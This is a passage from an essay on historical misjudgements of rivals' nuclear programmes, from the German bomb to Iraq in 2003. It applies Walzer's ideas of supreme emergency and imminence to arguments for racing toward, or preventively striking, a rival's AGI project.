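Firmer evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies into Europe. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist. According to The New York Review of Books, he suited the job partly because he knew many of the German scientists personally and knew nothing first-hand about the American bomb, so he could question prisoners without revealing secrets about it. Documents from Rennes and Eindhoven led the mission to the University of Strasbourg,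 which the Allies captured in November 1944. Big Think reports that the team found several physicists there disguised as medics but learned nothing from interrogating them.

Their papers were more useful. *A German Bomb* (The Concord Review, 2023) recounts that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the physicist the mission most wanted, was away in Germany but had left his calculations and letters behind. He was the official's son whose job in Berlin had worried Einstein five years earlier. The papers also included correspondence with Heisenberg, according to HistoryNet. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time".

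Goudsmit still wanted to confirm this, and Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German scientists and their equipment. Wellerstein therefore doubts there was a single moment when the Allies "knew". They grew steadily more confident over about eighteen months, some much faster than others.

### Why the estimates were too high

Compton treated American progress as a measure of German progress. As American scientists became more convinced that they could build a bomb soon, they became more worried that the Germans were already building one. This reasoning had some merit, since the laws of physics were the same in both countries and German scientists knew that a bomb was possible. But those scientists judged the work to be harder and riskier than the Americans did, and their government chose not to pay for it.

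The Germans also judged their rivals by their own progress, but reached the opposite conclusion. Having decided that a bomb was too difficult for them, they thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed. This kind of inference therefore exaggerates the danger when the country making it is optimistic about the technology, and understates it when the country is pessimistic.

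Respect for German talent pushed the estimates in the same direction as Compton's reasoning. Scientists in Germany had been the first to split uranium, in 1938, and Heisenberg and Weizsäcker were among the leaders of the field. Other senior American scientists, including Harold Urey and Ernest Lawrence, warned against underestimating them. Their talent was evidence that Germany could understand how to make a bomb, but not that it had decided to build one or could spare the factories.

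Secrecy made both errors hard to correct. Frisch and Peierls wanted to keep their work secret in case a rumour set German scientists thinking along the right lines. They also expected the Germans to be able to hide theirs, so a lack of evidence of a German plant did not rule one out.

This problem became less serious as the Americans learned how much a bomb required. Frisch and Peierls had estimated that about a pound of separated uranium would be enough to explode, and had warned that a much larger figure would make the bomb harder to build. By December 1942 Bush's committee put the figure at about 15 kilograms, roughly thirty times as much. It was planning a 4,600-unit separation plant costing $150 million, as part of a programme it expected to cost about $400 million. A German effort on that scale would have been hard to miss, so British intelligence's failure to find one was much stronger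 evidence in 1943 than it would have been in 1940. Wellerstein agrees with a reader of his blog that the growing cost of the American project made a German bomb look less and less plausible. There was still a worry that the Germans had stumbled on an easier method.

Some of the people who gave the warnings also had something to gain from them. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine, but points out that it also supported Compton's case for speeding up his own project. The uncertainty was convenient for Groves too, because a German bomb was so unacceptable that even the possibility of one could justify almost anything.

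### Was the fear reasonable?

The fear of a German atomic bomb was probably reasonable until about the middle of 1942. Wellerstein thinks it was arguably not unwarranted up to then. Belfield regards the whole race as a mistake, but says the scientists were arguably right, given what they knew, to join a project meant to deter Hitler. Germany had a head start, capable people, some uranium and a government that would plainly have used the weapon.

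However, this evidence made it reasonable to believe only that Germany might be building a bomb and might finish first. It did not support Compton's date. His statement about bombs in 1943 depended on a condition, and he could not know whether it was true. Bush's committee was more careful, giving a range for the German lead and admitting that it was close to guessing.

By 1944 the fear is harder to defend as a belief about how close the danger was. Groves thought that nobody had ruled out a German bomb, and that a disaster so large had to be ruled out before he could ignore it, but he did not think a bomb was near. His reasoning is sensible as a policy for building a deterrent, but it makes a test of imminence much too easy to pass. Any sufficiently frightening danger would count as imminent until someone disproved it, and hardly any evidence short of occupying a rival's country could show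 that the rival had no secret programme.

Walzer asks leaders to study a danger closely before they invoke it. By that standard, the Americans did poorly on German activity, at least at first. Bush's committee had consulted Army intelligence but could say almost nothing useful about the German programme in its report, and it asked for another $315 million about a year before Groves set up his intelligence group. In the same report, the committee forecast the American programme to within months. It saw a good chance that production would begin by the middle of 1945, and the United States dropped its first bombs that August.

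### What the fear justified

The physicists building a bomb were not attacking anyone, so they broke no rule of war and did not need Walzer's exemption for supreme emergencies. Even a modest chance that Hitler would be the only person with an atomic bomb was a good reason to start building one, whether or not the danger was imminent.

Walzer's remark about the scientists' "own supreme emergency" is somewhat puzzling, because he says that the discovery of November 1944 ended it, although the danger itself had largely vanished two years earlier. He may only mean that the scientists felt themselves to be in one. But dating its end to the discovery also fits his treatment of Churchill and Norway, where he judged how close the danger was by what people could see at the time.

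The project exposed bystanders to some risk. Bush's committee thought there was a very slight chance that an accident in the reactor process would destroy all life over a large area. It suggested that the plant might have to go to an isolated site, where only the staff would be in danger, instead of the originally planned site in Tennessee. The committee was willing to move the plant to protect the neighbours even though it believed that Hitler might be a year ahead, which is close to what Walzer asks of people who impose risks in a good cause.

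Frisch and Peierls warned from the beginning that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, and that this might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They wanted Britain to have it mainly as a counter-threat, to deter Germany from using one.

Walzer comes close to saying when an attack might have been justified. He cites C. P. Snow's novel *The New Men*, in which most of the atomic scientists give a "conditional no" to using the bomb, meaning they would drop it only if there were no other way of saving the war against Hitler. Walzer says he has been defending this view. By that standard, a belief that Germany was a year from a bomb would not by itself have justified destroying a German city, because the Allies could instead threaten retaliation or attack the programme directly. They did attack the Norwegian heavy-water plant at Vemork, a raid that Walzer discusses under double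 effect.

The project's leaders were thinking about more than deterrence well before the fear of Germany faded. In December 1942 Bush's committee said the project needed to produce one very powerful bomb and be able to follow it with others, which might end the war if the enemy were already wavering. It added that the question of continuing the work would remain even if the war ended first, because the United States had to be among the nations that used atomic power. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they were considering using the bomb against Japan. Wellerstein also sees some indications that Roosevelt might have used a bomb on Germany in early 1945 if one had been ready. By then Germany was losing the war and had no atomic bomb, and the emergency Walzer described was long over.

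The programme did not depend on the fear that had started it, and few of the people working on it left when that fear ended. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 and later wrote that without a German bomb "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". No other scientist there is known to have resigned for this reason, though Wellerstein notes that Rotblat may have had other motives. Belfield, drawing on Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*, reports that the authorities threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. A commenter on Belfield's essay points out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information, and suggests that people who have invested heavily in such a project are slow to abandon it.

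Some of those who stayed objected to how the government might use the bomb. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived of the chain reaction and helped bring about Einstein's letter, organised a petition that about 70 scientists signed. They asked that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and they recalled that the bomb's original purpose was defence against the Nazis. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month. Walzer regards the bombings as a crime that no emergency excused, since Japan had never posed a threat like Hitler's and the Americans had not tried to negotiate.

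Einstein said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, he "would never have lifted a finger". His regret is reasonable, but it doesn't show that he was wrong to write to Roosevelt in 1939, when nobody could have known they would fail. There is a stronger case against the people who kept working on the bomb after they had evidence of the German failure.

### The missile gap and the comparison with AI

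American officials also overestimated the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. Belfield's account again follows Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation at the time. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. A surprise attack with that many missiles might have destroyed most of the American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to be turning missiles out "like sausages", and dissenting views from the Army and Navy received little attention. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones, and the government classified it above Top Secret. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets could have built many more missiles but had chosen not to, so the Americans had probably misjudged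 their aims as well as their strength.

Belfield worries that something similar will happen with AGI. He imagines well-meaning researchers supporting a crash programme because they believe a rival, most likely China, has a better than one-in-ten chance of building it first. If the rival is not racing, their programme would mainly bring a dangerous technology forward before anyone had made it safe. He advises researchers to be highly confident that a rival programme exists before they join a crash programme, and to look for evidence in spending, computing power and the movements of top researchers. The Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* (2023) makes a similar comparison with the missile gap and argues that believing they are in a race can push companies and governments to cut corners, whoever is ahead.

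Readers of Belfield's essay raised two good objections. The first is that he has the benefit of hindsight. Hitler might have chosen differently in 1942, and if the scientists had waited until they were highly confident, they might have waited too long, as Frisch and Peierls feared. Belfield accepts that the early decisions were defensible but puts more weight on what happened after better information arrived. The second is that he chose two cases of overestimation. He replies that he meant them as a cautionary tale, not a claim that overestimation is the most common mistake. He also mentions cases of underestimation, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb.

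The AI claim is also harder to establish than the claim about a German bomb. Britain was at war with Germany when Frisch and Peierls wrote, and the United States had been at war with it for six months when Compton gave his warning, so none of them had to argue that Hitler would use a bomb if he got one. The only doubt was whether he would have it soon, and some of the best physicists in the world were badly wrong about that. A forecaster who says that China's progress towards AGI puts other countries in imminent danger has to get the same sort of question right and also show that China would attack or coerce them.

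## The American atomic monopoly and the first Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take much longer than that to build one, which shows that forecasters can also underestimate how close a rival is. This error supports people who fear a rival's AGI. But the United States did not use its monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, which counts against their view.

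### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) follows the American estimates year by year. In October 1946 analysts expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, though they cautioned that any estimate ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork". By December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could have a bomb before 1953 and were almost certain that the Soviets could not have one before 1951.

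In July 1948 CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent President Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. He gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest that was "remotely possible". The CIA repeated these dates on 24 August 1949. Five days later the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan.

An American weather plane picked up radioactive traces of the test on 3 September, and Truman announced the news on the 23rd. Burr (2009) notes in a collection of declassified records that three days before the announcement, the CIA's analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Hillenkoetter told Congress that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". The test came about ten months before his earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable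 one.

The earliest date the analysts thought feasible was meant to be cautious. The State Department explained in a note to the July 1949 estimate that military planners used these papers and wanted to be on the safe side, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. The test still came before that date.

### Why the forecasts were too late

The analysts relied heavily on uranium supply in their estimates. They knew from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviet Union had little high-grade ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up foreign sources and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts believed that this had held back the Soviet programme, although by 1946 the Soviets were mining poorer but usable ore in the Urals.

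Some evidence of this reached the CIA but made little difference. From the end of 1946, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, whereas the United States made three to five tons a year. The Soviets could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month with that much calcium. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the shipments pointed to two large reactors, but they kept their estimate of Soviet ore despite this evidence that it was wrong, and concluded that the Soviets did not have enough ore to run the reactors.

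They also estimated the Soviet timetable from the American one. They assumed that the Soviets had at best a small reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, added the time the Americans had then taken to make a bomb, and arrived at January 1950 as the worst case. But the Soviets, unlike the Americans, knew for certain that a bomb would work, could read what the Americans had published after the war, and had captured or recruited German scientists who knew how to make uranium metal.

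The Soviets also had spies in the Manhattan Project. As late as July 1950, the analysts still did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from this. Burr reports that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without a two-year saving, they would have tested a bomb in 1951, still about two years before the date the CIA thought most probable, so espionage explains at most about half of the error.

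Judging a rival's progress by American progress had led Compton to expect a German bomb too soon in 1942, and it now led analysts to expect a Soviet bomb too late. They assumed that the Soviets would need as long as the Americans had, but Stalin had ordered an all-out effort and his scientists could copy the Americans. A front-runner's own timetable is a poor guide to how hard a rival is working or how much it can copy, and this seems just as true of AI.

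The evidence Truman had in July 1948, which is what counts for Walzer, gave him good grounds for thinking that a Soviet bomb was years away, but it was fourteen months away. Anyone worried about AGI can fairly say that official forecasts may not give enough warning. This is a good reason for a government to prepare for the earliest plausible date, since defences built too early usually cost only money, but a much weaker reason for killing innocent people, because the danger will usually be further off than that date.

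### A small stockpile

The American monopoly was weaker than it looked. According to declassified Department of Energy figures (1993), the United States had 2 atomic bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that the military thought it would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, and that in 1947 it had no teams to assemble the few it had. A witness remembered Truman looking "grim and gray" when he learned this.

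Very few people knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that hardly anyone could say whether the country had five, fifty or five hundred (described in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

Delivering the bombs was also difficult. At the end of the war, the air force had 46 bombers modified to carry them, and only 23 were still operational at the end of 1946. It did not fully deploy a bomber with intercontinental range until 1951, so an attack before then would have depended heavily on bases abroad.

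### Berlin and the calls for a preventive war

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States announced on 30 June that it would stay in the city and supply it by air, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the decision. Three weeks later James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held.

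Wellerstein (2025) describes the meeting in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, using the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Truman said that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. He did not think the United States should use it "unless we absolutely have to". Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused Forrestal's request.

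In September 1948 Truman tacitly approved a policy that left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. The officials who drafted it warned against giving the Soviets the slightest reason to think that the United States might refrain from using the bomb. A few days later Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision, but that he would make it if necessary.

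The United States used its atomic monopoly as a deterrent but got surprisingly little else from it. Stalin backed a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded Berlin while only the United States had atomic bombs. In the year and a half before the blockade, American nuclear diplomacy concentrated more on Britain than on the Soviet Union, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

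While the monopoly lasted, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped that the United States would threaten the Soviets with war unless they accepted world government or international control of atomic energy. Perkins (1994) distinguishes this conditional proposal from the view that the West should simply go to war. According to Gentile, the idea of striking an enemy before it could launch an air attack on the United States also became widespread among American military thinkers, though they were often cryptic about it because it meant attacking first.

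These proposals relied on the idea that the monopoly was a last chance to act, because once the Soviets had a bomb they could answer an American threat with their own. But anyone who believed the CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet bomb thought there were several years left. American leaders didn't know when they had reached the last months of the monopoly, so they never had to decide whether to act before it ended. Their restraint is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what a government would do if it believed its lead was about to end.

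### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the early years. With 9 or 13 bombs and few aircraft to carry them, it could have done terrible damage but could not have won a war with them. The shortage doesn't explain why Truman never issued an ultimatum like the one Russell wanted, since the size of the stockpile was secret and he could have bluffed. However, if Stalin had called the bluff, Truman would have had to back down or fight.

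Fighting would probably have meant a long land war. In May 1949 a committee of American officers examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs in about 30 days (Harmon, Rice and colleagues 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). Assuming that every bomb reached its target, the committee estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. Even so, the committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender, and thought it would make most of the population more willing to fight. It also thought the attack would not seriously hamper the Soviet army's initial advance into Western Europe, although fuel shortages would weaken the army later.

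The officers still thought the advantages of using the bomb early in a war would be "transcending". They reported near the end of the monopoly, so their findings can't have caused the restraint of 1946 or 1948, though planners had worried about the Soviet army well before the report.

Truman's moral reluctance seems to have been genuine. He expressed it in private, where he had little to gain, and acted on it when he refused Forrestal during a crisis. Lilienthal wanted that refusal and may have recorded Truman's scruples with particular care, but the decision was plainly Truman's. But Truman also kept approving tests and building bombs, so his scruples meant he would have needed a stronger reason to use them, not that he had ruled it out.

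There is less evidence about public opinion. Gentile's point about the first blow suggests that advocates of preventive war expected the public to dislike it. In 1948 the Secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, complained that some people were questioning on moral grounds whether the United States would use atomic weapons at all, but he seems to have been worried about opinion within the government.

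American leaders also had less reason to attack than advocates of preventive war supposed. Steury notes that throughout these years the CIA told the leaders that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West.

These factors all favoured restraint, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. The practical limits were probably the main reason a preventive war was unattractive, and Truman's reluctance best explains why he would not move towards using the bomb during the blockade. Nobody can tell from this case whether he would have been as restrained if he had had a thousand bombs and expected an easy victory.

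### Was the Soviet Union in a supreme emergency?

If a country is in a supreme emergency whenever a hostile power has a weapon that could destroy or dominate it, then the Soviet Union was in one in 1946. The United States had just destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs. In March it set up Strategic Air Command, which, as Holloway describes, became the leading force in a strategy built around atomic attack. The danger was also closer than the danger from a rival's AGI is today, because the atomic bomb already existed.

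If the American monopoly put the Soviet Union in a supreme emergency, then Walzer's doctrine would have permitted Stalin to kill innocent people to break it, for example by attacking the towns where the Americans made their bombs. Few people who worry about a Chinese lead in AI would accept this. But if the monopoly did not create a supreme emergency, then a rival that has AGI does not create one either, and a rival two years away from AGI is even further from doing so.

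Walzer limits the exemption to people fighting a just war, so Stalin's government, as a tyranny, might have had no right to it. But the 2.7 million people who might have died under the American plan had as much right to live as anyone else, and a government's crimes do not make an attack on its people any less imminent. The difference between the two regimes may affect who can invoke an emergency, but it does not make possessing the bomb an imminent danger.

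The better explanation of why there was no emergency is that the United States had not committed itself to an attack. Its 1949 plan was for a war that Soviet aggression had forced on it. The Soviets could also protect themselves in another way, by building their own bomb, and they did.

Soviet leaders could not read Lilienthal's diary and had to guess at American intentions. American analysts had the same difficulty once the Soviet Union had its own bomb. From October 1949 they tried to estimate how the bomb affected the chance of a Soviet attack. They didn't think they could infer this from the bomb alone, and agreed that they first had to re-examine what the Soviet Union wanted. In the resulting CIA estimate of April 1950, which the National Security Archive has published, they reported wide differences of opinion among the agencies.

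### Another regime, another technology

The obvious objection is that Truman's restraint does not show that other leaders would have held back. Hitler would hardly have done so, and Truman himself thought it a good thing for the world that neither Hitler's people nor Stalin's had discovered the bomb first. There is some evidence that the bomb made Stalin bolder. Burr says it encouraged him to support North Korea's plan to invade the South, though that was a much less extreme step than an atomic attack on the United States.

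This reply is right that one democracy's behaviour over four years doesn't guarantee anyone else's. But a person who makes it is now arguing from the character of a particular government rather than from possession, and so needs evidence about what that government intends.

AI might also remove the practical limits that held the United States back. A state with AGI might run as many copies as its computers allowed, instead of waiting years for a few dozen bombs, and might find ways to win without a long land war. If the shortage of bombs and the Soviet army were the main restraints in the 1940s, the monopoly is weak evidence of how a state without those restraints would act.

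If the United States or China gained AGI first, however, the other's nuclear weapons would still limit its power, a constraint the United States did not face before 1949. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to provide a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its missiles. In his view, even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AGI could not safely invade such a country. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders who fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them might strike first, even if the fear is mistaken.

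## Iraq in 2003 and the argument from a last chance to act

Truman's government let its atomic monopoly end without attacking, but in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without waiting to see how close Saddam Hussein was to having nuclear weapons, partly on the ground that once he had them, it would be too late to stop him. People who fear a rival's AGI need a similar argument, because a rival that is still training models has not attacked anyone and may not plan to.

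The American government was deciding whether to start a war with Iraq, whereas Walzer asks which rules of war a government may break in a supreme emergency. Only the idea of a close danger carries over from the first question to the second, but it should carry over fairly strictly. If a danger is too distant to justify fighting a rival's soldiers, it is hard to see how it could be close enough to justify killing the rival's civilians.

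### The case for not waiting

In *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the National Security Strategy of September 2002, the White House argued that the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to what terrorists and "rogue states" could do and wanted to do. Lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies or air forces before calling an attack imminent, but the White House said these enemies would use weapons that they could hide easily and deliver without warning. The United States would therefore act first if necessary, even without knowing when or where the attack would come. RFE/RL quoted another line, which promised action against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". PBS (2002) reported that the doctrine would support the campaign for a possible pre-emptive war to remove Saddam.

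It is sensible not to rely on massed troops as a warning sign if an enemy can send a weapon in a shipping crate. But the White House also said that a greater threat makes inaction riskier and strengthens the case for acting early. This reasoning lets the size of a danger make up for a lack of evidence that it is close, which Walzer's two separate criteria are meant to prevent.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had no nuclear weapon and not enough material to make one. They estimated that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until 2007 to 2009 if it had to produce the material itself, but could have one within several months to a year if it obtained the material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it did not think the evidence showed a full effort to build a bomb.

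President Bush emphasised the shorter estimate. In a speech that month, he said Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it made, bought or stole a lump of enriched uranium a little larger than a softball. In January 2003 he rejected calls to wait until the threat was imminent, arguing that tyrants and terrorists do not announce their plans and that any response would come too late once the threat had fully emerged.

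The shorter estimate, like Compton's warning of German bombs in 1943, depended on a condition that nobody had shown to be true. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team that the United States and its allies sent to look for the weapons, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The group also concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

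These findings came too late to settle what it was reasonable to believe before the war. But United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the nuclear inspectors told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The inspections gave the American government a way to learn how close the danger was, and their results suggested that there was still time.

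### Walzer on Iraq

In his 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer says that the 2003 Iraq war was a response to neither an Iraqi attack nor an imminent threat of one. He also thinks it was unnecessary. Since 1991 an embargo had kept out arms, inspectors had looked for forbidden weapons, and American aircraft had enforced no-fly zones over the north and south of the country. Walzer calls this system of containment "highly effective" because it prevented both weapons development and mass murder.

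Walzer thinks the American government was arguing that Iraq had an evil regime, which had committed aggression and massacres before and would do so again. This differs from the standard argument for preventive war, in which a state says that its rival's growing strength will soon leave it helpless. Iraq's supposed weapons could not have been the whole reason for war, he says, because France has such weapons too and nobody proposed to invade France. He replies that states may use war to stop the evil that others are doing, but not the evil that they are capable of or have done in the past.

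The two arguments probably depended on each other. Saddam's record gave people a reason to think he would use a bomb, and the prospect of a bomb gave them a deadline for acting. Warnings about AGI often combine the same two concerns, the character of the rival government and the speed of the technology. Both concerns could be justified even if the rival has not begun to act against anyone.

Walzer thinks the most plausible argument for the war is that containment was costly and risky and could not last for ever. The Survey Group's account of Saddam's hopes lends this argument some support. Walzer answers that the calculation favours war only if we are optimistic about how much harm the war will do, and that we are not morally allowed such optimism when we impose the risks on other people. The same objection applies to a leader who expects a strike on a rival's data centres to have limited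 consequences.

Walzer is more permissive about what he calls force short of war, such as embargoes and no-fly zones. He thinks states may use it preventively against a brutal regime that has attacked or massacred people in the past and may do so again, provided they shield civilians, because such measures lack war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. Restricting sales of advanced chips to a rival would be milder still. Sabotaging a nuclear power's data centres is harder to classify, because nobody could be confident that it would stay short of war.

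### What is the imminence requirement for?

The 2003 Iraq war revived an old dispute about when a state may strike first in self-defence. A strict traditional formula allows it only when the need is instant and overwhelming and leaves no time for deliberation. Critics who would drop this rule say that imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary.

In *Defending Imminence*, Ferzan compares the argument for the Iraq war with the defence of battered women who kill their sleeping abusers. Such a woman may have nowhere to go, the police may be unable to protect her, and trying to leave may be the most dangerous thing she can do. She may also be too weak to defend herself once an attack begins. Like Bush, she can ask why she must wait for an imminent attack if the harm is inevitable. Some American courts once accepted this reasoning. In 1870 a Kentucky court suggested that a man whose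 enemy kept threatening his life might kill that enemy wherever he got the chance.

Ferzan thinks this misunderstands self-defence. A state or a person may need to harm others to survive and still have no right of self-defence against them. A sick man may need to take another patient's medicine to survive, but that patient has not attacked him. On Ferzan's account, self-defence is a limited right to respond to aggression, and imminence turns a possible aggressor into an actual one. She compares imminence to the *actus reus* of a crime, the guilty act that the law requires in addition to a guilty mind. Her view therefore favours reading imminence as a threat under way.

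This may be harsh on the woman in her example, but the woman's abuser has already attacked her, perhaps many times, and it seems natural to say that his aggression continues while he sleeps. Someone could accept the woman's defence for that reason without accepting that fear of a future attack is enough. Iraq had not been attacking the United States in this way, and a country that is only developing AI has not been attacking its rivals either.

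The legal philosopher David Luban defended a limited case for preventive war in 2004. He argued that imminence matters because of how likely an imminent attack is, and that a more distant attack can sometimes be just as likely. But he thought a general permission for preventive war would make wars far too common, so he would allow it only against threats from rogue states. He identified these states by their militarism, violent ideology, record of violence and growing capacity to do harm, and did not think a state's growing power was enough by itself.

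In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed principles for self-defence against armed groups such as terrorist organisations. Under these principles, whether an attack is imminent depends on how immediate and probable it is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be later chances to stop it with less harm to bystanders. A state need not know exactly where the attack will take place. Having a last chance to act is relevant, but only alongside evidence about the attack itself. Bethlehem wrote the principles for groups that are often already carrying out attacks, so they don't transfer easily to a state at peace.

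The choice between these views can determine whether a soldier may fire. In *Just Strike*, a master's thesis, the American air force officer Huntsman (2018) imagines a soldier in Afghanistan who sees a man digging a hole beside a road that convoys use. She thinks he is planting a bomb, but no convoy is coming. An American soldier could fire at her discretion because her rules refer to hostile intent, but a British, French or German soldier could not, because their rules require an immediate threat.

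Huntsman's own definition of imminence requires a commander to justifiably believe both that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack and that the last opportunity to prevent the attack is about to pass. This seems better than either condition alone, because the first identifies someone who may be liable to be attacked and the second explains why the defender cannot put off the decision.

Walzer's own test for striking first is similar. He permits this at what he calls the point of sufficient threat, which requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. His example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had expelled United Nations troops, massed its army on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and its president had said that if war came, Egypt would aim to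 destroy Israel. Israel depended on reservists it could not keep in uniform for long, while Egypt could keep its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely.

Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war, so he does not require an attack to be certain or only hours away. He does consider whether the defender can safely wait, but that is only one of his three conditions. A writer for FindLaw similarly counts the Egyptian threat of 1967 as imminent, but treats the Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in 1981 as only a potential threat.

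In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need and could have moved quickly towards a bomb. But in March the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that the agencies did not think Iran was building one. Someone who considered the capability intolerable could say that the last chance to act was near, while someone who required a decision to build a bomb, let alone to use it, could say that there was no imminent danger. After the strikes Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, which made both its capability and its intentions harder to judge. In September 2025 *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) still described American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear efforts as "ongoing" and compared it to what states might do about a rival's AI.

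### The argument applied to AGI

The last-chance argument may be stronger for AGI than it was for Iraq. If Saddam had acquired a bomb, the United States could still have threatened to retaliate, as it did with the Soviet Union after 1949. The White House had to argue that such threats might not work on a leader willing to gamble with his people's lives. A decisive lead in AI, if one is possible, could make even a sane and cautious rival impossible to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks, could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. This might soon turn a country's slight lead into a large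 one.

There might also be little warning. Egypt had to move an army before it could threaten Israel, and other states could see it doing so. A state with a decisive lead in AI might not need to prepare anything that its rivals would recognise as an attack. If they had to wait for an attack before acting, they would already have lost and could no longer prevent the harm, even if it was still years away. Britain's danger in 1940 seemed close partly because Britain was running out of ways to win, and the argument about AGI describes a similar loss of options.

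Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which each state would deter its rivals from bidding for dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the paper, warns that a nation "on the cusp of wielding superintelligent AI" would be a national security emergency for its rivals. In a scenario where Beijing gets there first, it concludes that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

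This claim is narrower than the slogan about winning the race. A country on the cusp of superintelligence is much further along than one that forecasters expect to have AGI in a few years. The proposed response is also less extreme than what Walzer's exemption covers, since it threatens machines rather than innocent people. The claim is partly a prediction about how states would behave, and states can behave that way without being justified.

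Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that threatening sabotage can be proportionate and justifiable when a rival is seeking complete power. They expect states to treat a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, because no state can trust another not to use it. They say American promises would not reassure Russia. They are probably right about Russia, but their argument bases imminence on what a rival will be able to do. Walzer rejects that step, saying that assuming the worst about a neighbour's intentions is cynical rather than prudent, and that a state needs some act to judge the intentions by.

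The article in TIME suggests a way to avoid the question of intentions. It says that the United States would be in danger whether or not Beijing could control the AI it was building. An AI that escaped control could harm other countries without anybody intending it. But a country's own project is dangerous for the same reason, so the argument doesn't support racing.

### When would the last chance be?

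A state that claims this is its last chance to act is claiming to know roughly when prevention will become impossible. In 2003 the American government's estimates of how long Iraq would need to build a nuclear weapon ranged from several months to about six years, and the shortest depended on Iraq buying fissile material, a purchase nobody had detected. Dates for AGI are at least as uncertain. Even a correct date would not establish when the last chance to act is, because a lead could become irreversible before AGI or well after it.

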